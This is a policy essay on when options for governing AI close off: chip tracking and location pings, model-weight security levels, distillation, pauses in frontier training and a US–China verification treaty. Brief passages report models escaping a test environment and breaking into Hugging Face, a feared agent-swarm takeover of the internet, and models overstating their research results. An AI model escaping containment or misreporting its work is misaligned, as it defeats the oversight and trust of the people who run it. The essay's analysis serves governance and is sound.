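At 3.3-fold annual growth, the stock rises tenfold in just under two years. The world has already passed the middle row, since Nvidia's 2026 output alone equals 23 million H100s. Better algorithms make the problem worse. If the compute needed for a given model falls sixfold a year, the 25,000 chips needed fall to about 4,200 after one year. Because the stock also grows, the share of it that officials can safely lose shrinks about twentyfold. A count of bomb material has the same weakness, but the amount needed for one bomb stays roughly constant.

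Strictly denying export licences can make chips harder to track, because buyers who cannot get a licence may turn to smugglers instead of buying through licensed sales, which leave a record. As China makes more of its own chips, a growing share of the world's stock will never appear in American records.

### Chips that can show where they are

Several proposals would let officials check a chip's location after its sale. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, tested whether five kinds of method gave verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable results. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" verification passed. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler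 can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling rates, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They recommend pings for routine checks and inspections for following up suspicious results. But they warn that policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings of pings. For example, if an owner disconnects a chip, officials learn only that it has stopped responding.

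Congress is considering such a requirement in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Companies could comply through inspections, attestations or pings, whichever the Commerce Department chose. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

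A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in early December Congress was still negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defence bill. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is too slow, and that "periodic" inspections might give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

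### How long a new feature takes to spread

A requirement for new chips does nothing about chips already in use, so full coverage has to wait until the old ones retire. Suppose that sales grow by a factor G every year and that every chip lasts L years. If all new chips have the feature from now on, the share of installed chips still without it after t years is

$$U(t) = \frac{G^{-t} - G^{-L}}{1 - G^{-L}}$$

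for t up to L. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The table uses that rate and assumes a lifetime of five years. It starts from 40 million H100-equivalents, roughly the total that Nvidia's 2026 output would imply at that rate of growth.

| Years after the requirement starts | Share of installed capacity without the feature | Old capacity still in use, in H100-equivalents |
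|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 million |
| 1 | 39% | 39 million |
| 2 | 15% | 38 million |
| 3 | 5% | 34 million |
| 4 | 2% | 24 million |
| 5 | 0% | 0 |

The share of chips without location verification falls quickly because new chips soon outnumber old ones, but the number of such chips hardly falls for three years because most were sold shortly before the rule began. An official could truthfully report 95% coverage in the third year while 34 million H100-equivalents still lacked location verification. Most of these would be in large data centres that officials could find by other means, but a secret project would need fewer than one in a thousand of the 34 million.

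Delay matters for the same reason. If Congress passed the Act in December 2026 and the Commerce Department took the full year, the number of chips without the feature would grow from 40 million to 100 million before the requirement took effect. The last of those chips would go out of use at the end of 2032. For complete coverage by the end of 2030, the requirement would have had to take effect at the end of 2025.

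A software update could shorten the wait. The Institute for Progress says ping-based verification needs no additional hardware, so Nvidia might be able to add it to some chips that customers already own. A company that bought its chips legally would probably install the update if its supplier required it. Someone with smuggled chips would have a strong reason not to, so the update would be least likely to reach the chips that officials most want to find.

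### What to watch

Several organisations publish figures that could show either option closing:

| Indicator | Publisher | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Epoch AI | How much computing power China can make for itself |
| Wafers that Chinese firms use for HBM | SemiAnalysis, a research firm | Whether memory still limits Huawei |
| Size of the largest Chinese data centres | Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis | Whether China can concentrate enough chips for large training runs |
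| Sales to China of machines that bond chips together | Besi, a Dutch toolmaker | Whether China is preparing to stack processors to make up for its older lithography |
| Licensed sales to China | Nvidia and the House Foreign Affairs Committee | How far the United States has relaxed denial |
| Smuggling prosecutions | US Department of Justice | The minimum number of missing chips |

The indicators for denial are fairly good. SemiAnalysis expects China's main memory maker to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, so an observer could notice within months if it was ahead of schedule. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and observers can check this against new satellite pictures. Barnett's claim that no reliable indicators exist before a point of no return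 is therefore too strong here. Governments can measure China's progress, but they have not agreed on a threshold for how much is too much.

His claim is more convincing for tracking. Analysts know roughly how many chips the world has and how quickly the number is growing, and they can calculate how many a secret training run would take. But they have only rough estimates of how many are missing. More prosecutions could mean that smuggling has increased or that investigators have become better at finding it. Published estimates of the capacity of China's data centres differ by a factor of 15, even though the buildings are large and visible from space.

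## Keeping model weights secure

Officials who lose track of a chip can sometimes find it again, because somebody has to house it and power it. But a finished model is a file, and someone can make a copy that works exactly as well while the owner keeps the original. Weight security therefore comes closer to having a true point of no return than chip controls or training limits do.

### Why nobody can take a model back

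A government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way to prove it to a rival, because copying a file need not leave any evidence. Inspectors could check South Africa's account of its bomb programme because enriching uranium uses up material and leaves waste. Barnett points out that ordinary training already puts many copies of a model on different chips, and that developers save more copies along the way. Even tamper-proof records would not rule out hidden copies, because somebody could still have taken the weights from the hardware, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider.

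The point of no return depends on what the intervention is meant to achieve. If a rival needs proof that nobody has the model, the point comes when training ends. If the aim is to keep the weights from a particular country, it comes when that country first steals them. Even then, the public may not get the model, because the thief may want to keep it to itself. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the weights from spreading if only a small group has them, though they could hardly be sure they had succeeded. Authorities can't stop the spread once thousands of strangers have downloaded the file. A theft can be harder to date than a public release, because the victim may never learn that it happened.

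Each model also has its own point of no return. A thief who copies this year's model does not get next year's, so the developer can still protect the newer one. A model that could copy itself and keep itself running would be even harder to withdraw.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. The government could thus have the models withdrawn within days and reverse its decision less than three weeks later. If Anthropic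 had published the weights, people who had downloaded them could have kept using the models.

Theft of access is also easier to undo than theft of weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody had accessed the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report.

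### Five levels of security

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. Each level describes the strongest attackers a developer could probably keep out.

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
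| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' top-priority operations |

The leading laboratories are at about level 3, according to a mid-2026 assessment in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In December the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Anthropic had already said in August that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, and that no frontier developer met that standard. Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic could not reliably stop a determined state, though they dispute whether it fully reaches level 3.

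Outsiders can't easily check how secure a company is. Anthropic lists ten controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights, but it has withheld its caveats about six of them. Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder. It is spreading its models over more data centres, some less secure than others, and AI is helping attackers faster than it helps defenders. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways to misuse its models.

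### What the highest level requires

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists who want AI developers to be able to reach level 5. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed to defend against attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It would put a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code could run. Staff would work in shielded rooms, and nobody could be there alone.

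One of the simplest protections is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The largest open models are about a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits). A model that size could leave in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the hardware allowed only 1 megabit a second, it would take about three months, giving guards far longer to notice. The slower connection could still carry about 20,000 words of text a second, enough for a lot of internal research, but training one model across several sites would be very difficult.

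A bandwidth limit does much less to protect knowledge of how to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some training methods. A country that steals them still has to train its own model, but may need much less computing power to do it.

Some security work has to start years before it is needed. Developers need special buildings, as well as chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on that computer's main processor, and their security design does not cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues say that chip security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to approach chipmakers while the hardware is still being designed. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the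 government's help.

Security also slows research, which gives each company a reason to wait for its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry once AI can replace a company's researchers or double the pace of progress. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone, and commits only to "moonshot" research on security. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says in Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND has outlined several ways to oversee them, including a government programme to authorise developers for federal use and an industry body to certify them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 report, proposes a national sprint to reach that level.

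### When the work has to start

The Task Force began in March 2025 and hopes that developers can be secure against states by 2028 or 2029, which implies a lead time of roughly three to four years. It also wants developers that have made the long preparations to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. The preparations and the switch therefore have separate deadlines for starting.

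Thiergart and colleagues think a company would most need level 5 as it approaches fully automated AI research. In their March 2026 draft, they noted that OpenAI expected automated researchers by 2028 and that Anthropic's chief executive thought AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. The table shows the results of subtracting the lead times from those dates and, for comparison, from a later one.

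| Automated researcher arrives | Last start, if already prepared (6 months) | Last start from nothing (3 years) | Last start from nothing (4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | Mid-2026 | Start of 2024 | Start of 2023 |
| Start of 2028 | Mid-2027 | Start of 2025 | Start of 2024 |
| Start of 2030 | Mid-2029 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2026 |

If the companies' forecasts are right, a developer that has prepared nothing has already missed the last date it could have started and still finished in time. Even the Task Force's three-year schedule would end slightly too late for an automated researcher arriving at the start of 2028.

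A developer that misses the date may still avoid a theft. Suppose it starts from nothing in December 2026, takes three years to reach level 5, and has an automated researcher from the start of 2028. The weights would be exposed for nearly two years. If a state had a 30% chance each year of stealing them, the chance of theft over two years would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If partial improvements halved the yearly risk, the two-year chance would fall to about 28%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why a company that can't reach level 5 in time should still improve its security.

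The developer could also delay building the model until it can protect the weights. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that a company may lose America's lead at the worst possible moment if it builds an automated researcher before it can secure it. As evidence of weak security, Harjas cites a cybersecurity startup that broke into OpenAI in July. Anthropic objects that if one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That matters less if the main danger is theft, because rivals can't steal a model the developer hasn't built.

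### How long protection is worth having

Securing a model's weights no longer keeps its capabilities scarce once someone publishes an equally good model. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. As of December 2026 the best open models are Chinese and still some months behind. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, according to researchers, these models are helping China catch up with the United States.

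The gap may be larger in practice than test scores suggest, because developers who are catching up can train for the tests. In cybersecurity, estimates of the gap depend heavily on the task. Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks but in hours". More than 100 security experts and executives, who wanted the June order lifted, replied that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Fortune (2026) reported research by the security firm AISLE suggesting that small open models could find several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE had shown those models the relevant code, which made their task much easier than searching a whole program.

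A capability reaches small machines later than large ones. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The more important date for a limit on training comes sooner, because the largest open models already fit on the sixteen H100s that the proposed treaty would leave unmonitored.

Three years of work on security can be worthwhile even if it protects a lead of only a few months, because the same buildings and chips would protect every later model too, so the developer could keep renewing its lead. A few months' lead may also become more valuable once a company has an automated researcher. The company could use it to widen the gap, and a thief who took it would gain a research workforce as well as a product. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological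 advantage, which is plausible for an automated researcher even if ordinary models lose their lead within months.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also gain some of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains another model on them. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

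Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One American official told the agency that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese developers' models would also improve through their own research, so their public releases can't settle this. A better test would compare how quickly they match abilities that American companies sell with how quickly they match abilities those companies keep private. If distillation is the main cause, they should take much longer to match the private abilities.

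Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic shows customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the notes that Fable 5 writes between actions. Other models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts gained less ability in coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company says the defences are "not yet highly robust". Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that it is especially hard to stop rivals from buying other people's conversations with a model.

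Distillation has no single point of no return, because a developer can stop a suspicious customer from collecting more answers but can't retrieve the ones it has already sent. The June order could therefore withdraw Fable 5, but it couldn't undo what rivals might already have learned from it.

### Publishing weights on purpose

There are good reasons to publish a model. Its users don't have to send private data to another company, and researchers can study it closely. ekr (2026) argues that people need open models from providers they trust, because a model from an untrusted provider may behave maliciously even on their own computers. The June withdrawal also supports openness, because security teams that relied on Anthropic's models lost them overnight, and nobody could have taken away a model they were running themselves.

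But whoever has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is can release it in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so they could fix important software. It later put Fable 5 on general sale, with the same weights as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. At any stage the developer can still decide to publish the weights.

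Suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits worth 1 unit a month, and that publishing a dangerous one would cause harm worth 200 units. Six months of testing would forgo 6 units of benefit, so testing would be worthwhile if it had more than a 3% chance of revealing the danger and preventing the harm. The critics' best reply is that somebody else may publish an equally capable model in the meantime, in which case the developer has only delayed the harm. Publishing a model weaker than those already available adds little risk, so the irreversible step is the first release at each new level of capability. If open models trail closed ones by three months, someone else may take that step before a developer finishes six months of testing.

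## Pausing the training of stronger models

Besides securing a finished model or declining to publish it, a developer could stop training stronger ones for a while. During such a pause, people could keep using existing models, and researchers would have time to learn how to control AI before anyone makes it more powerful. How long a pause can last depends on who stops. A company that pauses alone has close rivals in its own country. A government can stop every company under its jurisdiction, but none abroad. A pause by all leading developers would need an agreement between the United States and China.

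### What changed in 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, after months of growing pressure. Anthropic had made a similar call in June, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In July OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help. OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

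Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He thought AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek wider agreements. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

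None of them had promised a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". President Trump dismissed even the milder proposal the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Each company can slow down by itself without legal risk, but it bears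 the whole commercial cost. A government order to all of them would largely avoid both the legal risk of coordinating and the commercial cost of slowing down alone.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). But OpenAI had already trained the model, and development continued. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for a new model.

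The US government chose self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

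Anthropic went a little further. Embedded evaluators have begun work there, and at the end of November the company promised not to use any new frontier model for research on stronger AI for 14 days after training it. It had also delayed its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei said the waiting period could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the promise hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. The waits would then delay it by at most 84 days in total, since Anthropic's researchers can use the previous model in the meantime.

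### How long a leader can stop

A leader that stops doesn't lose its lead at once. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled two countries developing AI, one behind the other. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed a, and diffusion, meaning the spread of the leader's methods, closes a share d of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

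$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + dG/a)}{d}$$

months. Suppose the gap is 100 points when the leader halts, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13% of the gap a month. The follower starts at about 16 points a month, which would take it to the leader's level in six months. But as the gap closes, there is less left to copy. After six months the follower still has about 30 points to go and is moving at less than half its original speed. It catches up after about 12 months, twice its original lag.

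Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. Gan chose the model's speeds to fit those figures, so the 12 months is not a finding. The model then implies that diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start, a share nobody has measured. With the simple formula and the same 12 months, the share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month one.

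Turning the formula round shows how much depends on that share. The table gives the catch-up time in months for two different lags.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 18.9 |

A government could pause for longer by slowing the follower. In the example with 100 points, halving the follower's own research, perhaps through chip controls, would extend the catch-up time from 12 months to a little over 16. Halving diffusion, through better security and limits on distillation, would have almost the same effect. Doing both would extend it to 24 months. But Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader, though still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months.

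The formula also shows why a company has less time to pause than a country. A company one month ahead of its nearest rival would have about two months if 80% of the rival's progress came from diffusion, and the rival may have just as many chips.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. The follower never overtakes the leader if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's full calibration, where AI speeds up research and chips accumulate, the leader normally spends half its computing power on making AI more capable. It could cut that share to just under 1% and stay ahead. If the leader cut it to 0.5% and spent a quarter of its computing power on safety, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months. This supports Amodei's argument, quoted by ABC News, that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little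 strategic advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

But slowing down still uses up some of the lead, which reduces how long the leader could later stop altogether. A government that intends to slow down now and pause later has to fit both within the same lead.

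The value of a year's pause depends on what researchers learn during it. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research. The improvement is large partly because Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts later danger by almost two thirds. The calculation also assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from both countries. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79%.

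### Restarting with more chips

Companies can keep installing chips during a pause because they need them to serve customers, so they can advance faster when they restart. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed. Research would therefore go twice as fast after a one-year pause.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Without a pause, it ends 18 months later, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates so much that the second half of the distance takes only about three months. Applying Gan's equations to pauses of different lengths gives these results, in months:

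| Pause | Time to the end without the pause | Time to the end after restarting | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, at the start | 18.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Two years, at the start | 18.0 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| One year, at the halfway point | 2.9 | 1.5 | 10.6 |

A one-year pause at the start would delay the end by only about five months. The same pause at the halfway point would delay the end by almost the full year, but developers would then cover the second half in six weeks instead of three months. People would have half as long to notice a problem and react during that half, to which Gan attributes three quarters of the danger.

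Gan's risk figures leave out much of this problem. Gan counts the danger of training stronger AI per step in capability, so in the model a faster jump adds risk only by leaving less time for safety research during the jump. The build-up might also be slower than Gan assumes. If capacity doubled every nine months, which is closer to recent growth, research would restart about 1.6 times as fast after a year-long pause. A pause might also reduce spending on chips, since companies would expect the chips to bring in less new business.

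Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, the United States would build its new AI data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, neither country could easily defend its sites, but each could destroy its own before the other captured them. Both would then go back to smaller reserves of chips agreed in advance.

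A country that pauses alone can't use this remedy. It could promise to restart with only as much research computing power as it had when it stopped. In Gan's scenario, after a one-year pause, it would then use an eighth of its enlarged capacity for this research instead of the usual half. The promise would be hard to keep if a rival had nearly caught up.

Even with the build-up, one of Plan A's writers thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none. The writer estimated a 95% chance of a great future with a well-run ten-year version of the plan, 50% with ten years of uniform limits on computing power and no exemption for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal judgements about an international slowdown, and a pause by one country would be shorter. Still, they suggest that what researchers are allowed to do during a slowdown matters at least as much as having one.

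### AI that automates AI research

AI that can automate AI research is the main development that would close off the option of a pause. Until then, a rival's progress depends partly on how many skilled researchers it has, but afterwards it can run copies of a model instead. In the 100-point example, a follower whose own research became five times as fast would catch up in about 4 months instead of 12. The leader would also gain more from each month of continued work, so it would give up more by pausing.

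A pause might still be possible after AI can automate research. Gan's scenario begins at about that point and still has room for one. But a government would already need laws and inspectors in place, because the most important decisions could come within a few months. Kaplan and Amodei both want developers to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, unless humans can oversee it. The arrival of automated research is therefore a sensible deadline for being ready to pause.

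Forecasts of that date differ widely. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. The two forecasts are for different events, since full automation usually means automating human work in general, of which AI research is a small part.

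Their probabilities for a more similar event are closer. The AI Futures Project sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Suppose a government needs a year to pass a law and set up inspections. If Erdil's 20% builds up evenly over 2027 and 2028, the last start dates are these:

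| Forecast | Confidence of being in time | Ready by | Start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Even odds | End of 2027 at the latest | End of 2026 at the latest |
| Erdil | 90% | Start of 2028 | Start of 2027 |
| Erdil | 80% | Start of 2029 | Start of 2028 |
| Erdil | Even odds | 2040 | 2039 |

A government that wants 90% confidence would have to start preparing almost immediately, even if it accepts Erdil's forecast. The 90% and 80% dates may still be slightly too late, because AI would probably automate AI research before it surpassed every human expert. The choice between 2027 and 2040 matters much more for a government that would accept even odds, or for one deciding whether to stop training now. A single company could stop within days without a law, so its deadline depends more on its rivals than on how long it needs to prepare.

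Direct tests give some support to the longer forecasts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The test is hard to repeat because each published discovery may end up in the next model's training data.

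A model that can't invent a major method may still speed up research by writing code and running experiments. The AI Futures Project based its shorter forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already accelerating work at one company. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways.

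Regularly published figures would be more useful than a single assessment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. The first measure tracks the closing condition most closely. A government could use it as a trigger if every leading company reported it the same way and evaluators could check the numbers, but someone would still have to decide what share is too high.

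### Pausing too early

A pause can also come too soon to be useful. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Amodei thinks this made little sense, because models at the time could barely act as agents and were not capable of significant deception. He compares studying the risks of advanced AI in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models provide far better evidence, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

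Plan A gives a similar example. If researchers had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they might have had to discard most of their safety work afterwards. An early pause can also use up public support and a country's lead, making it harder for that country to pause later, when pausing matters more. This argument applies less to preparation, because a register of chips or a tested inspection method would have been useful whatever design came next.

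Waiting has a human cost as well. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people who are alive today, all of whom will eventually die if medicine stays roughly as it is. For them, he argues, developing superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a fatal illness. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400. Developing it would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above

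$$1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

This doesn't mean people should accept a 97% risk if they can reduce it by waiting. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk is 20%, a year's delay would be expected to save lives overall if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The case for waiting therefore depends on how quickly safety improves. Counting future generations, whom Bostrom sets aside, would justify longer delays for smaller reductions in risk.

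Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favours moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A late pause is also better in Gan's scenario, where stopping for a year at the halfway point gains twice as much time as stopping for a year at the start. But the halfway point comes only three months before the end, so a government that took four months to order the pause would miss it.

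## A verified agreement between the United States and China

A country that pauses alone has to restart before its rival catches up. If the United States and China paused together, neither would fall behind the other, and they could stop for years instead of months. But each government would suspect the other of training stronger models in secret. How long an agreement can last depends on how much secret work inspectors might miss, and on how soon that work would give a country a decisive advantage.

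### Two proposals

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using today's models. Governments would limit training runs and cap unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents. Their intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Owners would move the chips to monitored sites, where inspectors would at first need constant physical access. Engineers would meanwhile develop tamper-resistant devices so that the chips could do more permitted work with fewer inspections.

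Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. They therefore want the two countries to bring in every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could weaken it.

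*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends but does not predict Plan A, in which the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers could keep building stronger models under joint audit. All chips would go to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect, and companies would publish how they train their models. In the early 2030s both countries would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and have those AIs work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

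Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, gives three reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why the countries should not take much longer than a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as New START and the Iran deal did. Better chips and algorithms may eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's equipment. A country may also have hidden some chips from the start, and it can do more with them the longer the agreement lasts.

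### Checking what a data centre does

Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres are used only as their owners declare, and that no large unknown ones exist. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends computing power as a promising basis for both tasks, because frontier AI needs so much of it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. He thought the initial monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

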